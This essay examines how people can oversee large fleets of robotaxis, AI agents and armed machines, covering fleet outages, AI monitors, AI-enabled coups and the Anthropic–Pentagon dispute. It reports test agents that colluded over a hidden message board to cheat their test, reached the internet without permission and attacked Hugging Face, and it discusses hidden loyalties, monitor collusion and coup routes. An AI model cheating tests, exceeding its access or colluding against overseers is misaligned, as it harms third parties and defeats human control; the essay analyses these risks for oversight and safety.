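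The city had trouble reaching anyone who could help. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline Waymo keeps for them. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. It adds that a California law requires such companies to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds from July 2026.

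If 1,500 requests had reached 70 assistants at once, each assistant would have had about 21 to answer. At a minute each, the last car would have waited 21 minutes. The real requests were spread over hours, so most waits were probably shorter. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many operators there were for the cars in service. The calculation therefore shows only that such a queue could easily form, even with far more supervisors per machine than in the example.

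Most of these cars may not have needed help. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and it says they worked well in smaller outages. One car can safely stop and wait for confirmation, but hundreds of cars stopping at once can block ambulances. Waymo responded by giving the whole fleet information about power cuts so that the cars could proceed "more decisively". In the fan-out formula, this increases the time a car can work alone. The change was probably right, but people will check fewer of the cars' decisions in the next power cut.

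Better cars could leave Waymo less prepared for an emergency. In its letter, Waymo told Markey that its cars request help less often per mile than they used to, and that staffing would change accordingly. If cars request help half as often and the company employs half as many assistants per car, an ordinary day runs as smoothly as before. But if an unusual event makes every car request help at once, the wait is twice as long. Waymo's director of product management told San Francisco's supervisors that the company forecasts demand and can bring in more assistants when necessary, which helps only if it can find them faster than the queue grows.

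The power cut is weak evidence about the safety of robotaxis in general. Waymo says that over its first 127 million driverless miles its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Auditors can test such a claim because crashes are fairly easy to count. A fleet could be safer than human drivers on nearly every day and still obstruct a city when the traffic lights fail. Human drivers were also stuck in the gridlock, and Waymo blames most of it on the outage itself.

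### Why many machines can fail as one

A second fleet stopped in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police began to receive reports at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go cars, which belong to the technology company Baidu, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer estimated that at least 100 cars had stopped (The Express Tribune, 2026). Police reported no injuries and suspected a system failure. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that some passengers waited for hours and that videos showed other vehicles running into stationary robotaxis.

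Both stoppages were small examples of the correlated failures Christiano describes. In San Francisco, an external event triggered the stoppage, and the cars all followed the same rule in response. In Wuhan, the fault seems to have been in the company's own system, although the police were still investigating when these reports appeared.

Average reliability can hide the risk of many machines failing at once. Imagine a thousand delivery robots, each with one chance in a thousand of breaking down on any given day. If the breakdowns are independent, about one robot fails each day, and one mechanic can cope. Now suppose the robots fail only through a shared fault, which has one chance in a thousand of stopping all of them on any given day. The average is still one breakdown a day, but the mechanic waits almost three years on average and then has a thousand robots to repair at once.

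A count of machines overstates the number of independent actors when many of the machines run the same model. Three doctors who read the same scan may each notice something the others missed, but three copies of one AI model given the same information will tend to make the same mistake, so their agreement is little extra evidence that they are right. Ten billion robots running one model could therefore behave more like a single decision-maker than ten billion separate ones, at least when they all face the same situation.

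Copies do not always behave alike, because they have different tasks and receive different information. Most of the dark traffic signals in San Francisco did not cause long stoppages. Companies can also reduce the risk of many machines failing together by running several different models and releasing updates to a few machines first. Both precautions cost money, and a gradual release would not have protected a fleet against a situation that arose only after every car had the same software.

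Many such situations will probably arise. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo had begun operating in 15 US cities by August 2026, and that its cars kept encountering situations they had no script for. Each discovery can improve the entire fleet, which is an advantage over human drivers, who mostly learn from their own mistakes. But somebody has to encounter the problem first, and in a correlated failure a large part of the fleet encounters it at once.

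### Twelve hundred agents and one message board

Software agents are harder to supervise than cars because they act faster and their failures are harder to see. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Greenblatt (2026), one of the independent investigators, estimates that about 1,200 agents were involved. They ran in separate sandboxes (closed-off test environments) but used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test. This cooperation led to the attack, which about 700 of the agents joined.

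*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Before the investigation, people thought only one or two agents had attacked the company. The agents produced all of these messages and files within a week, but a person who spent a minute on each would need about 146 eight-hour days to read them. Greenblatt adds that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, so even a daily review would have come too late to stop the method from spreading.

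OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. By its own account, an internal team saw an agent use the message board and reach the internet without permission in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On 5 July OpenAI detected an incident, closed the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed the tests. The repairs happened to erase the message board, but the leaders who handled the response did not know the board existed or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. The period that OpenAI defined as the incident began two days later.

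Both people and software had noticed something, so a shortage of watchers does not fully explain this failure. The people with the authority to stop the tests did not receive the information in a form that made the danger clear. More agents per supervisor could make this worse, because each supervisor would have more alerts to sort and less time to work out what they meant. But OpenAI could have missed the pattern even with fewer agents if its teams had been equally slow to share what they knew.

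Afterwards, OpenAI said it would restrict network access during tests, isolate risky projects and monitor its models' reasoning more closely, alerting staff within 30 minutes, according to CyberScoop. Restricting network access may be the most dependable of these measures, because it limits the harm even if nobody reads the alert in time. But grid controllers and delivery fleets need a network to work, so this measure suits tests much better than an AI-saturated economy.

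The investigation also shows how much outside inspectors depend on the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. In that time, three people who each worked eight hours a day and read one item a minute could have covered fewer than 9,000 of the 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI also controlled redactions, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what their report notes. The access was valuable, but OpenAI granted it voluntarily, after the harm had occurred.

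The agents were only partly independent. Two models carried out the attack, according to CyberScoop, and one internal research model did most of it. About 500 of the agents on the board did not join. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, but the message board let what one had learned influence hundreds of others. Communication can therefore cause machines to fail together even when they have different tasks and do not all run the same model.

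### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu model the economics of the supervisor shortage in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). They argue that once AI agents can do most measurable work cheaply, human verification becomes the scarce input, and growth depends on how much of that work people can check. Verification includes auditing behaviour and taking responsibility for results.

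The model compares two costs for each task. The cost to automate falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify falls much more slowly, because people have limited time and often have to wait to see how something turns out. The difference between the work agents can do and the work people can afford to check is what Catalini and colleagues call the measurability gap. They divide work into four zones:

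| Zone | Automating the task | Checking the result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Cheap | Affordable |
| Runaway risk | Cheap | Too expensive |
| Human artisan | Difficult | Affordable |
| Pure tacit | Difficult | Too expensive |

The danger lies in the runaway risk zone. Suppose a company earns $10 for a task that an AI agent does for $1, and a proper check would cost $12. The company makes $9 if it skips the check and loses $3 if it checks. If one unchecked task in a thousand goes wrong and does $50,000 of damage to other people, the expected damage is $50 per task, so society loses a net $41 per task on average. Competition makes this worse because a company that checks will lose business to one that doesn't. Catalini and colleagues call the unpriced damage a "Trojan Horse" externality and want liability rules that would make companies pay for it.

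The number of people competent to check the machines may also shrink if companies automate junior jobs, because people become experts partly by doing routine work. Experts can also hasten their own replacement by recording what they know as training data. A robotaxi company can train someone in weeks or months to respond when a car needs help, but learning to judge a bridge design or a change to a power grid takes years of practice.

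This model helps explain why supervision looks easy from the chatbot-centred view. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code, whose output a person can check in seconds. A user can see at once that a hand in a picture has the wrong number of fingers, but can't tell that quickly whether a year of maintenance decisions has weakened a dam.

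The conclusion that the gap must keep widening assumes that checking will continue to take a lot of work, but the model does not measure how much it takes. Checking can take far less work than doing the task, just as confirming a crossword answer is easier than finding it. Sensors can record whether a robot used too much force, and a simple program can test whether a delivery schedule leaves a town without food. The model is most persuasive for work whose harm appears late or has no agreed measure. It is weaker for robotaxis on an ordinary day, since crashes are immediate and easy to recognise.

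### Letting AI supervise AI

The main proposed solution to the shortage of human time is to have AI do the supervising. An AI monitor can read every log and does not get bored. A company can also run more copies of it as the number of machines grows. If each person oversees 600 AI supervisors and each of those oversees 600 machines, one person covers 360,000 machines. Ten billion machines would then need only about 28,000 people on duty. AI supervisors would also help with surges. If they handled 99 per cent of the queries in the earlier example, each of the 16.7 million human supervisors would face an average of 0.6 queries instead of 60.

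Using AI supervisors largely solves the problem of speed and numbers. An AI monitor could have read 70,000 messages as the agents wrote them, which no human team could have done. Monitoring every act also avoids the main weakness of random audits, because it can catch a rare fault the first time it occurs. But the people at the top see only what the AI supervisors pass on, so their control depends on how well the supervisors choose what to report.

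The benefit of several AI supervisors depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two monitors misses one harmful act in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only one in 10,000. If they are copies of the same model with the same information, they may miss the same acts, in which case the second monitor adds nothing. Even if only one harmful act in a thousand falls into a blind spot that the monitors share, they will jointly miss about 11 times as many as independent monitors would.

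Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence for this reason. The objection is strong when a model checks its own copies, but it does not rule out automated checking in general. A weighbridge or a simple program that compares deliveries with orders does not share a language model's blind spots. Monitors from different developers are probably somewhat independent, though less than they appear if the developers use similar data and training methods.

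Supervisors also have to investigate alarms. Suppose ten billion machines each perform a thousand acts a day, and a monitor raises a false alarm on one harmless act in 10,000. That would produce a billion false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, they would take up 42 per cent of the time of the 50 million supervisors, the same as one query per machine. A monitor with ten times the false alarm rate would produce more alarms than the supervisors could investigate. Raising the threshold for an alarm would reduce the number, but the monitor would then miss more real faults.

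The July incident is evidence for both sides. The monitoring tool raised an alert before the attack, which suggests that automatic detection can work. But OpenAI still failed to stop the agents, so better detection would not have been enough without people who understood the alert and could act on it. Giving AI supervisors the authority to shut down machines would remove the delay of waiting for people to act. But it would also add a new source of correlated failure, because a mistake or a hostile instruction could shut down a whole economy's machines at once.

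Trust is a separate problem from independence. Two monitors with different blind spots could still cooperate with the machines they are supposed to watch, as Christiano fears AI systems might do if a joint takeover seemed likely to succeed. The OpenAI agents were in separate environments, yet they helped one another against their developer's rules without anyone telling them to. But they were not supervisors, and they all had the same kind of test to pass, so the incident doesn't show whether an AI system assigned to report misconduct would cover it up.

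People could test a monitor by planting faults. Inspectors might insert a thousand harmful acts into the records it reads and count how many it reports. If it reports 990, it misses about one in a hundred faults of that kind. The test would take about as much human time for ten billion machines as for a million. The result would be misleading if the monitor could tell planted faults from real ones, or if the real faults were of a kind nobody had thought to plant. Inspectors would therefore need enough practical knowledge of the machines' work to keep inventing new tests.

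## Robots as soldiers and police

An inspector who catches every fault still needs someone to enforce the remedy. The fourth premise of the risk argument is that machines hold most of the means of force. If that is true, enforcing any court order would depend on what armed machines do when a judge and a commander give them conflicting instructions.

### Why rulers have needed people

Anyone who holds power by force needs other people to staff the checkpoints, read the letters, make the arrests and guard the prisons, and each of these people can refuse, desert, warn the victims or change sides. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* points out that one per cent of East Germans served as informants, on top of the full-time staff of the Stasi, the secret police. In a country of some 16 million, the state had to recruit and trust about 160,000 informants.

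Relying on people also makes plots hard to keep secret. If a plot needs *n* people, and each independently gives it away with probability *q*, it stays secret with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When *q* is one per cent, ten plotters keep the secret 90 per cent of the time, a hundred 37 per cent, and 500 less than one per cent. Real plotters do better than this because they choose their partners carefully, but they still gain a lot from needing fewer partners.

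In Petrograd in February 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired on demonstrators and killed dozens. The next morning they mutinied, killed one of their officers and went to get the neighbouring regiments to join them. Tens of thousands of soldiers had joined the revolution by nightfall, and the tsar abdicated within days.

Refusal can also fail. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against the demonstrators in Beijing. The government arrested him, and his army went into the city under other officers. A refusal protects people only if enough others join it, and they may join only if they expect it to succeed. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh similarly describes how officers in a military coup tend to back the side they think will win, so plotters seize the broadcasting station early and announce that they have already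 won.

### How machines remove the need

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could let a small group seize power. In each, AI replaces people whose cooperation the group would otherwise need.

One is open loyalty to a person, where a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer to him alone. He can present each replacement as a way to save money or lives. Rulers have also sought this loyalty from people. In August 1934 the German armed forces replaced an oath to people and fatherland with an oath of obedience to Adolf Hitler by name. Some officers still plotted against him, which a machine built for personal loyalty would not do.

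Somebody with access to an AI system's training could also give it a hidden loyalty that ordinary tests do not reveal, so that it behaves normally until the right moment. If that system later helps to train new models or writes the control software for military robots, it could pass the loyalty on without the robots' engineers knowing. In a human army, by contrast, a secret faction has to recruit its members one at a time. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a model deliberately trained to misbehave when it saw a trigger could keep that behaviour through standard safety training. But their triggers were simple phrases, and a model would need much better judgement to recognise the right moment for a coup.

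The last way is exclusive access, in which a few people at an AI company or in a government get sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning. They may not need an existing robot army, because the AI could help them build one or disable everyone else's. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos is an early sign of this. As similar abilities spread, a smaller group can disrupt important computer systems at a time of its choosing. This would help plotters start a coup, but it would not give them anyone to govern with afterwards.

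A police state needs people to watch the population as well as people to make arrests. In his March 2026 essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates the cost of having AI models watch the feeds from all of the roughly 100 million security cameras in the United States. He assumes one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens (the small units in which the models process data) per frame, and ten cents per million tokens. That comes to about $30 billion a year, or a little over $300 per camera, and he expects the price to fall tenfold each year. The estimate doesn't include connecting the cameras, many of which record to a device on the premises. The government would also still need somebody to make the arrests, so surveillance and armed robots are more dangerous in combination.

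### The obedience dilemma

Suppose a commander orders an armed machine to clear a square. The commander has the final say if the machine carries out every order, but if it may refuse some orders, whoever decides which ones has the final say.

| What the machine does | Who has the last word | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | Whoever holds command | A commander turns it on the public |
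| Refuses what its designers forbade | The company that trained it | A supplier overrules an elected government |
| Refuses what it judges to be wrong | The machine | It judges badly, and so does every copy |
| Refuses unlawful orders | Whoever tells it what the law is | The law is unclear, or the commander rewrites it |

Patel asks whom armed machines should obey if alignment succeeds. He predicts that within 20 years AI will make up 99 per cent of the workforce in the armed forces, government and business. He does not explain how he reached that figure, and he is far more confident than the robot forecasts justify. But his question would matter even if the share were much lower.

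He thinks machines may need a moral sense of their own, since some disasters were averted only because people disobeyed. His examples are the East German border guards of November 1989 and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. He simplifies both cases somewhat. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at the Bornholmer Street crossing in Berlin, opened the gate after his superiors failed to give him usable instructions, so he was not refusing an order to shoot. Petrov reported the alarm to his superiors as a malfunction, and nobody knows how they would have reacted to a different report. Still, both men were free to use their judgement when following the rules would have been a mistake. A border robot that needed clear orders might have kept the gate shut, or followed its last standing instruction.

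The same freedom would worry any government that bought such machines. As Patel admits, "one person’s virtue is another person’s misalignment". He likes the idea of different companies giving their models different moral principles so that users can choose. This might work well for a household, but an army would be the user of its own robots, and a commander planning a coup would choose the model least likely to object.

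Another difference from soldiers is that robots running the same model would all obey an order or all refuse it. If 500 soldiers face a crowd and each independently has a one in five chance of refusing to fire, about a hundred will refuse, and their officer will almost certainly face a mutiny. If 500 robots run the same model, and it has a one in five chance of refusing the order, there is an 80% chance that none of them refuses and a 20% chance that they all do. If they all refuse, the government can't send in another unit, as it did in Beijing, unless that unit runs different software. Mixed forces would make partial refusals possible again, but would require testing and maintaining more models.

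### What happened in Egypt in 1250

The Mamluks were slave soldiers whom Muslim rulers bought as boys, mostly from the Turkic peoples of the steppe, and trained as cavalry. Rulers valued them largely because they had no relatives or land in the country they served, so a sultan who distrusted local troops could expect them to obey him against anyone. The Egyptian sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought many of them and made them the core of his army.

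Al-Salih died in November 1249, while a French crusade was invading Egypt. The Mamluks helped to defeat the crusaders early the next year. Al-Salih's son Turanshah then arrived to take the throne, gave offices to his own followers and threatened his father's men. In May 1250 a group of Mamluks killed him. They put al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, on the throne, followed soon afterwards by Aybak, one of their own commanders. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottoman conquest of 1517.

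Part of this applies to machines. Al-Salih had ended his dependence on local soldiers by creating a force that nobody else in Egypt could match. Its soldiers' loyalty did not pass to his son, who had no other force to use against them. A ruler who builds machines that obey only him creates the same problem for his successor, and perhaps for everyone else if he dies without passing on control. A constitution normally deals with this by requiring obedience to an office rather than to a particular person.

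The motives carry over much less well. Turanshah's killers feared for their positions and their lives, and they wanted things the sultan had never taught them to want. A robot need not want promotion or fear dismissal. If it obeys whoever holds a set of codes, it will obey a new ruler or a thief who gets them. The case for expecting machines to revolt therefore has to rest on evidence about how training produces goals, which the Egyptian example can't supply. That example is also only one case. Muslim rulers had used slave soldiers for some four centuries by then, and many of those soldiers served obediently.

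Machines that build their own replacements would also avoid a weakness of the Mamluks, a ruling class of soldiers that depended for centuries on foreign slave traders. The sons of Mamluks were born free and generally could not take their fathers' places, so the regime had to keep buying boys from abroad.

### Machines that refuse only unlawful orders

Many countries already require soldiers to obey orders normally, but don't excuse them for following an order that was obviously criminal. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, allows a soldier accused of a war crime to use a superior's orders as a defence only if he had a legal duty to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not "manifestly unlawful". Some lawyers and AI researchers want AI systems in general to be built with a duty to follow the law. The attraction for armed machines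 is that neither the commander nor the manufacturer would have the final say over what the machines do.

Having robots refuse illegal orders works best in blatant cases. A robot could surely recognise that an order to shoot prisoners is illegal, at least if it knew that they were prisoners. But a competent plotter would try to overthrow the constitution through orders that look routine. He would tell some robots to close three bridges because of a bomb threat, others to protect the broadcasting station, and others to keep everyone out of parliament until engineers had checked the roof. Each order would be lawful if the stated reason were true, and the robots would have no independent way to check.

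Stricter machines would refuse more unlawful orders, but also more lawful ones. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and a machine refuses 99 per cent of the unlawful orders and one per cent of the lawful ones. Out of a million orders, it would correctly refuse 99 and wrongly refuse 9,999, so only about one refusal in a hundred would be right. Commanders would soon demand an override, probably with good reason, and whoever held it would then decide whether the machines obeyed.

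Someone also has to tell the machines what the law is. Patel gives the example of the bulk collection of American phone records, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. A 2001 law let the government obtain "relevant" records, and the National Security Agency collected practically all of them on the theory that any might turn out to be relevant. A secret court approved this for years, but in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised it. A machine that followed the official interpretation would have helped collect the records throughout. To refuse, it would have had to put its own reading of the law above a court's.

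The government's lawyers could supply the interpretation, but they work for the person whose orders are in doubt. The manufacturer's lawyers could do it, but that would bring back the supplier's veto in another form. An independent court is the best candidate, because it can bind both the government and the manufacturer. It would need judges on duty at all hours and a way to send the machines rulings that the commander could neither block nor forge.

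Even a working court can leave it unclear who the lawful president is. After Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 presidential election, two men took the oath of office on the same day, one backed by the constitutional council and the other by the electoral commission and the United Nations. Robots built to obey the lawful president would have had to choose between them. Staying in barracks would also have favored whichever man already held the palace. A rule of obeying the lawful president could still be useful in ordinary times, much as laws against theft are useful even though they don't settle who should own disputed land.

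### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The argument over a supplier's veto reached the courts before any government had an army of robots. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the company gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind.

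On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic that the department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. These threats were hard to reconcile, because he would be calling the company a risk in one case and its services essential to national security in the other. When the deadline came, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation.

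The restrictions were contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used its models. It could only object or withdraw, which is a much weaker veto than a weapon that will not fire, but this was enough to lead to the confrontation.

Two courts then ruled differently. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had exceeded its powers under one procurement law. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department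 considered authorised and necessary (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require the company to have a bad motive, while the dissenting judge thought this law required one too.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. By 18 November, a robot instructed to obey only lawful orders would have waited more than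 eight months for an answer on whether this order was lawful.

The case against the company's position does not depend on how the government treated the company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Todd Blanche, speaking for the administration, said operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. This is a serious argument in a democracy, because voters can remove a president but not a company's board.

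According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Patel joined a brief in support of Anthropic. Even so, he says he would probably have refused the deal himself in Hegseth's place, since no army can let a contractor hold an off-switch for equipment it relies on. But he objects to the punishment, because nobody is free to decline to sell on the government's terms if the government may ruin a company for doing so.

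In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson treats the ability to use force as what finally decides whose rules hold. Patel quotes Thompson's argument that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy the company. Patel answers that AI is more like industrialisation than like a bomb, and that the government could buy from one of Anthropic's competitors. He concedes Thompson's point if only one organisation could ever build robot armies, and says that organisation should not be a private company.

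This dispute is less one-sided than either camp suggests, because the army can choose between suppliers. With six capable suppliers, no single company can dictate terms to the army, which weakens Thompson's fear. But the army can also choose the one with the fewest scruples. Patel expects freely available models to catch up within about a year, after which refusals by the leading companies would prevent very little. He therefore looks to laws and political norms against abuse by governments. The companies' refusals may help to establish such norms. Wiblin (2026) defends Anthropic against the charge that people who want AI regulated must accept whatever the government demands.

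### Weapons in use and the rules for them

Ukraine shows how fast the number of armed machines can grow. In March 2025 its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small piloted attack drones that year, three times as many as in 2024. These cheap aircraft each carry a single explosive charge, so most do not last long enough to form a standing army. A person usually flies each one by video and chooses what to hit.

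Because of jamming, software is taking over part of this work from people. When an enemy blocks the radio link, software on some drones keeps following the target the operator has already picked. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that this software could raise the share of strikes that succeed from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Few armies at war will decline gains of that size. But the software also weakens the off-switch, because a drone that has lost its radio link can finish an attack its operator wants to call off. Both sides also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which cannot be jammed and keep a person in control, though only as far as the cable reaches.

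US policy permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 version, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. These weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that any department contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause, which is meant to remove the suppliers' own limits but leaves the directive's in place. Fox News reports that the US military acknowledged using advanced AI tools in the Iran conflict of 2026 and said that people made the final decisions.

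Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. A group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to work out elements of an agreement. The group decides by consensus, so a single military power can block a text. The General Assembly votes by majority, but its resolutions do not bind states. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions.

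These talks would be of limited help with the obedience dilemma. The convention concerns armed conflict, while a coup or a crackdown uses force at home, where national law and human rights law apply. A rule that a person must approve every attack would also not stop a ruler who has a few loyal people to approve them. The rule protects the public mainly if those people might refuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic and the Department of War*, gives this as part of the reason for keeping humans in the loop, and credits Amodei with the point that a human approver could refuse an illegal order or report it.

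### What could hold a machine army in check

Machine armies have weaknesses that are easy to overlook in this argument. Most countries have several armed forces, and a plotter who controls the army's robots may still face the navy, the police and neighbouring countries. A ruler's orders reach the machines through human generals, who may refuse them. The machines also need batteries, spare parts and communications, all of which people can attack or withhold. For the next several years, at least, these are strong reasons to doubt that anyone could seize a large country with robots.

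These checks get weaker as automation spreads. Rival forces check one another only if they can fail separately, and an army, a navy and a police force that buy their control software from one company may share a hidden loyalty or a security flaw. A plotter also doesn't have to defeat every force. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces stood aside. Foreign rivals are a better defence against conquest than against a coup, since few governments will risk a war over who rules a nuclear-armed neighbour. Fear of those rivals is also a large part of why governments would automate their forces.

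Human generals remain a check as long as each controls something that nobody else can operate. If a president can send orders directly to the machines, a general who objects can only resign or speak out. By the earlier arithmetic, a plot that needs ten cooperative people instead of 500 is far more likely to stay secret. The machines' physical weaknesses diminish as they become self-sufficient, and matter less in a two-day coup than in a two-year war.

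The safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose are meant to preserve these checks on purpose:

- AI developers and governments would adopt rules that AI systems must not help with a coup, and that military and official systems must follow the law and serve no individual.
- Auditors would search models for hidden loyalties, and test their own methods on models in which colleagues had planted some.
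- Strong security would stop insiders and foreign spies from altering a model.
- Several independent bodies would share access to the most powerful systems, with records of how each one used them, so that no small group had such abilities alone.

For armed forces this probably means several suppliers as well, and command arrangements under which no single person can direct most of the robots.

Planting loyalties in an AI tests whether auditors can find them, much as planting faults tests AI monitors, though someone inside the company may know the tests too. Sharing access is harder because every additional body with access is another place from which a thief could steal the model, but it could let a legislature with its own AI advisers understand what the executive's systems were doing. Rules against AI helping with coups face the difficulty of the bridges and the roof, and are most useful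 against plotters who have to ask the AI for a plan.

A reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* commented on the LessWrong forum that leaders who take the danger seriously might install their own allies to supervise AI companies, so that any coup would at least come from their own side. The dispute over Claude makes this fear more concrete, because the government used a supply chain security law in what was a disagreement about who sets the limits on military AI. Safeguards that spread control among opposing parties and courts are less open to such abuse than those that appoint one supervisor.

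A state could also keep part of its forces human. If it used robots to defend its borders but people as police and as troops around the capital, a ruler who wanted to use force at home would still have to ask thousands of people to take part. The state would have to pay their wages, and some of them would be killed on duty. It would also have to keep the border robots from reaching the capital, because human police with rifles could not stop them for long.

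## Losing influence without a revolt

A government can keep its police and soldiers human and still lose interest in what the public wants. Governments have also needed people as taxpayers and clerks, and companies have needed them as staff and customers. If institutions serve people partly because of these needs, people could lose control of an AI-saturated economy even if every machine follows instructions and nobody plans to seize power.

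### What institutions have needed people for

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also influence institutions without trying, because institutions cannot work without them. A hospital that needs nurses has to offer pay and hours that nurses will accept, even if its managers care only about money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI can weaken both kinds of influence.

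The process starts in the economy, where employers replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better. People gradually lose their jobs and their say in business decisions. Once wages fall, people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want and more reason to supply other companies and their machines.

Culture also changes as AI systems produce more of what people read and watch and provide more of their companionship. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, criticises much of the case for gradual disempowerment but finds the part about culture illuminating. In the past, a belief that made its followers unproductive or killed them tended to die out, because a society of such people could not support itself. If machines do the work, the society can still support itself and the belief can spread.

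The state comes to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of workers. AI systems draft laws and run the administration, and the state no longer needs soldiers' consent because its forces are automated. The government may become more efficient while elections and protests have less and less effect on it.

Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. People without wages have less money for political campaigns, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies will hesitate to restrain them. Voters who spend their days with AI companions may also come to think that machines should have more power. A co-author of the paper replied to Davidson that the most worrying possibility is cultural, because people could quickly be persuaded that they should hand over power. Davidson answered that opinion may well shift that way, but he asked why the three systems would not instead keep one another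 working in people's interests, since they start out that way. This is a good question because mutual reinforcement by itself does not favour either direction.

### Dependence and the robot workforce

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a different mechanism, driven by competition. Once some companies work at the speed of AI, their competitors need AI to keep up. At first the systems write emails, but later they run whole departments and supply chains too large for anyone to follow. Each step is sensible because it saves time or money, but people lose the skills to take the work back, and switching the systems off becomes too costly. Armed forces also come to depend on AI, because an army without it would lose to one with it.

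Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will stop needing people, while Hendrycks and colleagues worry that people will become too dependent on machines to give them up. A country could have the second problem without the first. If half its workers still had jobs, the government would need their taxes and have a reason to listen to them, but it might be unable to act on their complaints about an AI system that ran the power grid.

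Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that AI systems would end up with effective control. Dependence alone does not justify that conclusion. Almost everyone in a city depends on its water company, yet a city council can replace the company's directors. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise caution that in their own model of gradual delegation, dependence does not necessarily lead to disempowerment.

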